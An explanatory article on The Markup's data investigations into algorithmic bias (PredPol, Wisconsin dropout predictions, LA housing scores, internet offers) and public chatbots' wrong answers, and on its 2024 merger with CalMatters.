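That December, The Markup and Gizmodo published an analysis of more than 5.9 million predictions, which reporters had found on an unsecured server. They matched the predicted locations to census data. The neighbourhoods that the software targeted least tended to be whiter and richer, and some went years without a prediction. The most-targeted neighbourhoods had more Black, Latino and poor residents, and a few received over 11,000 predictions.

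PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data incomplete, though he accepted that the reports appeared to come from PredPol. The company argued more persuasively that its software relied on crimes reported by victims rather than arrests, which depend more on where officers choose to go. This reduces one source of bias, but victims don't all report crimes at the same rate. Without an independent measure of crime, the analysis couldn't show how far the predictions exceeded the real differences between neighbourhoods. The reporters also couldn't establish how often police had followed the predictions.

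In October 2023 The Markup tested whether the predictions came true. It checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018, all for boxes that police had not patrolled, since a patrol might have prevented the crime. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a later report of the predicted type of crime, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate for burglary was 0.1%.

Crime in any one small box during a single shift is rare, so even a good forecast would usually be wrong. A comparison with randomly chosen boxes would show whether the software beat chance. For a police department, though, more than 230 predictions for every match is a poor use of officers' time. A Plainfield captain said his department had hardly used the software before dropping it. Geolitica was already preparing to close at the end of 2023, so the test can't have caused its closure.

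### Wisconsin's dropout predictions, April 2023

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated whether each middle-school pupil would finish high school on time. It used test scores, attendance and discipline records, but also race and family income. Schools saw a risk label beside each pupil's name.

The Markup's Todd Feathers obtained the department's internal analysis from 2021. Nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a pupil would not graduate on time were wrong. The false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils than for white pupils.

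Whether a false alarm does harm depends on what the school does next. Tutoring a pupil who would have graduated anyway costs some money, but a teacher who expects less of that pupil could do real damage. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied about a decade of the system's results and found that it ranked pupils by risk fairly well but found no clear evidence that it had raised graduation rates, which weakens the case for accepting the false alarms.

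The department's spokeswoman denied that the system was racist and described it as "math that reflects our systems". That reasonably describes the calculation, but it doesn't answer the complaint that schools were showing teachers a label that was usually wrong, and wrong more often for Black pupils. ISOJ credits Wei's years as editor with leading state and local governments to reform biased algorithms, but the claim is too general to tie to Wisconsin.

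## The CalMatters acquisition and its results, 2024 to 2026

On 18 April 2024, CalMatters announced that it was taking over The Markup. The idea came from David Boardman, who chaired The Markup's board. Over drinks after a journalism event in Charleston, South Carolina, he told his friend Neil Chase, CalMatters' chief executive, that CalMatters would be the perfect partner.

Nieman Lab's *Seeking “innovative,” “stable,” and “interested”* (2024), which includes Chase's account, dates the conversation between Boardman and Chase to 2023. Schiller and Friedlich (2024), in *Elections, AI, Mergers, and Investments*, place it in late January 2024, at the Local News Summit, which their organisations hosted. The later date is probably right, because Boardman and Chase talked about Los Angeles becoming the first city to outlaw digital discrimination, and the city council did not vote on that until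 24 January 2024. If so, the two newsrooms went from a conversation over drinks to a public announcement in less than three months.

### Why both sides wanted it

Syed said she had been considering a merger "in a general way" for some time, because The Markup had to be efficient with its money. Merging lets small nonprofit newsrooms share the costs of payroll, technology and fundraising. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom facing layoffs, had also explored a merger with The Markup.

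Chase was interested in The Markup's donors. In 2022 CalMatters got half of its revenue from foundations and another 42% from major donors, and only a couple of its funders also supported The Markup. A merger of newsrooms that share donors may turn two grants into one, but with so little overlap, Chase could hope to keep both newsrooms' funding. He spoke to several of The Markup's backers before committing and said they all liked the idea. He denied that the merger was a rescue, saying both organisations "would have been okay on their own".

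The journalistic reason for the acquisition was that many of the companies The Markup investigated were based in California, and Chase expected the state to shape technology policy well beyond its borders. He also thought The Markup's way of collecting data and building tools would help CalMatters' reporters on education, health and housing. Syed and Wei, writing to The Markup's readers, called California a "testbed for the nation". They and CalMatters cited the same two investigations in Los Angeles as evidence that The Markup's work was especially effective locally.

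### Homelessness scores in Los Angeles

Los Angeles has too little subsidised housing for its homeless population, so officials have to rank the applicants. They used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT. A case manager asked dozens of personal questions, on subjects such as drug use, ambulance rides and recent beatings, and converted the answers into a score from 0 to 17. A higher score was supposed to mean that the person was more vulnerable and should get a permanent home sooner. Case managers had instructions not to tell applicants their scores.

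Reporters for The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) obtained data on more than 130,000 surveys, going back to 2016, through public records requests. White people reached the highest-priority group more often than Black people year after year. These were the shares in 2021:

| Age | White | Latino | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 25 | 67% | 56% | 46% |
| 25 and over | 39% | 35% | 33% |

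The gaps alone don't prove that the questionnaire was biased. Black people made up about 9% of the county's population and 30% of its homeless people. If discrimination and poverty more often make Black people homeless while they are in fairly good health, an accurate questionnaire would give them lower scores on average. A better test is to check what later happened to the people scored, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

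In a study published in November 2023, researchers from two Los Angeles universities tested the questionnaire against data on who later went to jail, died or suffered another serious harm. They concluded that it favoured white people and was "not much more accurate than a random guess at predicting vulnerability", according to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024). Their conclusion supports The Markup's finding and is in some ways worse, because it means the score worked poorly for everyone.

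One likely cause is that people only describe their troubles to someone they trust. Dennis Culhane, a social policy professor, suggested that Black people were more reluctant to discuss their dealings with doctors and police. Chantel Jones, a Black woman living in a shelter, scored too low for housing the first time she took the survey. She later retook it with a case manager she trusted more, talked about her drinking and mental health, and scored higher. About a year later she moved into a studio apartment.

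It is less clear how many Black applicants missed out on homes because of their scores. A 2018 report found that Black people were slightly overrepresented in the region's permanent housing programmes. The data also didn't distinguish people whom the system had matched to a home from people who had found one themselves, so The Markup couldn't measure how a score affected a person's chances of getting a home.

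Shortly after the story ran, the city council unanimously told the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority to produce a reform plan. Nithya Raman, the councilmember who proposed this, said the investigation had "absolutely" spurred the council to act. The plan was due in April 2023, but the authority had still not delivered it in February 2024. It had, however, stopped putting the highest scores first, so that anyone with a score of 8 or more could get priority, and it no longer required a score for temporary housing. The authority had been planning to replace the questionnaire before the story appeared, so the reporting probably added pressure to a reform already under way.

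### Internet offers in Los Angeles

The second investigation, from 2022, compared the internet service that companies offered to households in 38 American cities. Companies were charging the same price for fast connections at some addresses and very slow ones at others. In nearly every city, the worst deals went disproportionately to areas that were poorer, less white or historically redlined, meaning lenders had once marked them as too risky for mortgages. In Los Angeles, AT&T was 21 percentage points more likely to offer slow service in the poorest neighbourhoods than in the richest.

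AT&T called the analysis "fundamentally flawed". But a California Community Foundation report released around the same time found a similar pattern at Charter, the city's dominant cable provider. Charter offered promotional prices for two years in wealthy areas and one year in poor ones. Charter called the report "intentionally misleading".

In response, the Los Angeles City Council voted 13–0 for a motion that, according to KFI AM 640's *LA City Council Moves to Improve Internet Access Equity* (2024), sought to update city law so that officials could investigate complaints of digital discrimination. This was narrower than the headline of The Markup's *Los Angeles Becomes First U.S. City to Outlaw Digital Discrimination* (2024) suggests. The article describes complaints, investigations and reports on trends, but no penalties. Relying on complaints may also miss much of the problem, since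 few people know what AT&T offers in other neighborhoods.

The motion asked officials to consider a federal definition that covers policies with unequal effects, regardless of the company's intent. That definition matters because The Markup had evidence about the offers but not about the motives behind them.

### The terms

No money changed hands. In Axios' *California news nonprofit CalMatters acquires tech news nonprofit The Markup*, Chase said, "you merge the two checking accounts together, and you keep paying the salaries." CalMatters brought 72 employees and about $12.5 million in philanthropic funding, and The Markup brought 28 employees and $5 million. The deal itself eliminated no jobs. About half of The Markup's staff lived in New York, and CalMatters did not require them to move.

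Chase stayed on as chief executive and Kristen Go as editor-in-chief, now with responsibility for both newsrooms. Wei took a new post as chief impact officer, to spread The Markup's approach through CalMatters and find new ways for its journalism to serve communities. Syed agreed to advise the organisation until 1 July, when she would start a job elsewhere. Newmark publicly welcomed the deal.

The announcements differed on how separate The Markup would remain. Axios reported that it would "continue to operate independently under the CalMatters brand", while CalMatters promised "a single integrated newsroom". CalMatters' description proved more accurate. The Markup joined in the summer of 2024, and that December its deputy managing editor, Soo Oh, told readers in *Our Real-World Impact In 2024* (2024) that the combined newsroom had three times as many reporters as The Markup had had alone.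 The Markup's newsletter, Hello World, had been on hold since September, according to the same article.

The Markup kept its name and its own website, where articles now describe it as "a part of CalMatters". In May 2026, its story list included new investigations and an item under the Hello World label. It also kept covering subjects outside California, as Syed and Wei had promised.

### The privacy promise

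Besides keeping other companies' trackers off its site, The Markup had promised to collect as little personal information about its readers as possible and never to make money from it. Staff asked Chase about this after the announcement. He said he admired the policy, but that CalMatters used data to give readers a better experience, such as by not offering them a newsletter they already received or by inviting them to an event near their home. He said this was one of several things "that we haven't figured out yet".

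Chase's examples didn't require third-party trackers, because a site can do all this with information it collects itself. But they did conflict with the promise to collect as little as possible. It is unclear what CalMatters eventually decided. Anyone can check part of the answer by running Blacklight, The Markup's tracker scanner, on The Markup's website, but a scan can't show how CalMatters uses its subscriber and donor lists.

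Online tracking remains one of The Markup's main subjects. In April 2025, The Markup and CalMatters revealed that Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, had been sending visitors' data to LinkedIn. The Markup reported that members of the House of Representatives cited the investigation when they demanded an explanation. The reporters then looked at insurance marketplaces in other states, including Nevada.

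### A union contract and seven layoffs

Both newsrooms had unions before the deal. The Markup's staff won recognition in October 2020. Their first contract set a minimum salary of $65,000 and gave new parents six months of fully paid leave, according to NewsGuild's *Journalists at The Markup secure first contract*.

After the acquisition, the two groups bargained together and ratified a joint contract on 10 March, according to NewsGuild's *A hard-fought first contract victory at Calmatters, followed by layoffs*. The post gives no year, but it was very probably 2025, because the post comes directly after an item from 17 January 2025 in NewsGuild's list of news. Management could now dismiss people only for "just cause", whereas The Markup's staff had worked at will in 2019. The contract also required labels on any published work made with generative AI and barred management from replacing an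 employee's position with AI. Parental leave was five months, one less than in The Markup's earlier contract.

A few days later, management announced layoffs of seven union members. The union said up to five more would have lost their jobs if it had not suggested other savings, which implies that CalMatters was short of money. The post does not include management's explanation or the number of laid-off members who had come from The Markup.

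The layoffs came about eleven months after the announcement, so they don't contradict the statement that the deal itself would cut no jobs. They are evidence against Chase's hope that two sets of donors would make the combined newsroom more stable, although it might have been worse off without both.

### New York City's business chatbot

On 29 March 2024, three weeks before the acquisition was announced, The Markup and the local newsrooms Documented and THE CITY published *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, which became one of The Markup's best-known stories. It showed that a New York City chatbot often got the law wrong. The city had launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 official web pages.

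The method was simple. Reporters asked questions that a landlord or shop owner might ask, and compared the answers with the law:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, since 2020 |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
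| Must employers tell staff about schedule changes? | No rules apply | Rules do apply |

The chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers. Ten staff members then separately asked the same question, and it told all ten that landlords didn't have to. The wrong answer was therefore not a one-off, but the reporters hadn't drawn a random sample of users' questions, so they couldn't estimate how often the chatbot was wrong overall.

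Other people soon found more errors in the chatbot's answers. A housing lawyer got it to say that landlords could lock out their tenants. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024), an Associated Press article, reported that the chatbot said it was legal to fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. The chatbot also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it told customers.

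The city's technology office replied that the chatbot was a pilot and had already given thousands of people accurate answers. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept it online, arguing that new technology improved by having its faults found in public. The city added a warning not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reported that the chatbot answered yes when asked whether it could be used for professional business advice.

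Oh's list of results from 2024 gives The Markup slightly too much credit. Oh writes that the city responded to the story by warning that the chatbot might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content", but that warning was already on the page when the reporters tested the chatbot. The city added a stronger warning about legal advice afterwards.

Nearly two years later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) found that the chatbot still had problems. It would refuse a question about business rubbish collection, then answer the same question in detail when asked again. Small changes in wording, or writing "nyc" in lower case, could also change the response.

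The technology office maintained the chatbot was more than 95% accurate and that only about 2.25% of responses drew negative feedback. The auditors countered that 71% of the feedback was negative. Both feedback figures seem to come from the same 50 complaints. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 of them left a rating. The office appears to have divided those complaints by the number of questions, while the auditors divided them by the number of ratings.

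Neither figure is a good measure of accuracy. People with a complaint are probably more likely to leave a rating, and a user who gets a wrong answer about tips may never find out. In a more useful calculation, the auditors divided the answers the office had counted as accurate by all the questions asked, which lowered the August 2025 rate to between 84.8% and 92.7%. That calculation still relied on the office's own judgement of which answers were accurate.

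Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and soon named the chatbot as an example of waste. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, but acknowledged that cutting it would do little to close a $12 billion budget gap. His spokeswoman told The Markup that a member of the transition team had seen the coverage by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested the cut to the mayor (*Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February, and City & State confirmed in July that it was gone (*Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*, 2026).

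City officials rarely say so plainly that a news story influenced a decision. But the story alone did not end the project, since Adams kept the chatbot after reading it. A new mayor who was looking for savings switched it off a month after a critical audit.

### Chatbots in California

The combined newsroom took the same approach to California's public chatbots. In May 2025, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom promised "near-real-time emergency information" from a new chatbot at Cal Fire, the state's fire agency (*California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages*, 2025). Two months later, The Markup reported that the chatbot failed on some basic questions about fires (*California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot*, 2025). It correctly listed active fires, but it couldn't help with evacuation orders, and CalMatters found that it couldn't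 accurately describe how contained a fire was.

The reporters also tested different wordings of the same question. According to KQED's *Cal Fire Rolled Out an AI Chatbot*, the chatbot gave a specific packing list when asked about an "evacuation kit" but not when asked about a "go bag", which is the same thing. A frightened resident is unlikely to try several synonyms, so this may matter as much as an outright error. Cal Fire said it was working on fixes.

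The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (March 2026) examined chatbots at community colleges. The Los Angeles district alone had approved contracts worth about $3.8 million through 2029. Some of the chatbots answer from campus websites and lists of common questions that staff update by hand, and they make mistakes when that material is outdated or doesn't cover the question.

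After the New York story, experts had told the Associated Press that other cities avoided errors by limiting the material their chatbots could draw on. The colleges' experience suggests that this works only if someone keeps the material current. College officials still valued the chatbots, which handled thousands of conversations a month, many outside office hours.

### Who leads what in late 2026

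In November 2026, the CalMatters staff page listed Chase as chief executive, Go as editor-in-chief and Wei as chief impact officer, the same posts announced for them in 2024. The Markup no longer has its own chief executive or editor-in-chief. Oh, still a deputy managing editor, is the most senior editor whose title includes both CalMatters and The Markup. The biographies of around ten other people, several of them engineers or data specialists, also mention both.

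Syed left for the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser, and became its executive director in 2024. The same year, Angwin founded Proof News, another nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology with data. One of its former reporters, Rebecca Plevin, now covers education for CalMatters.
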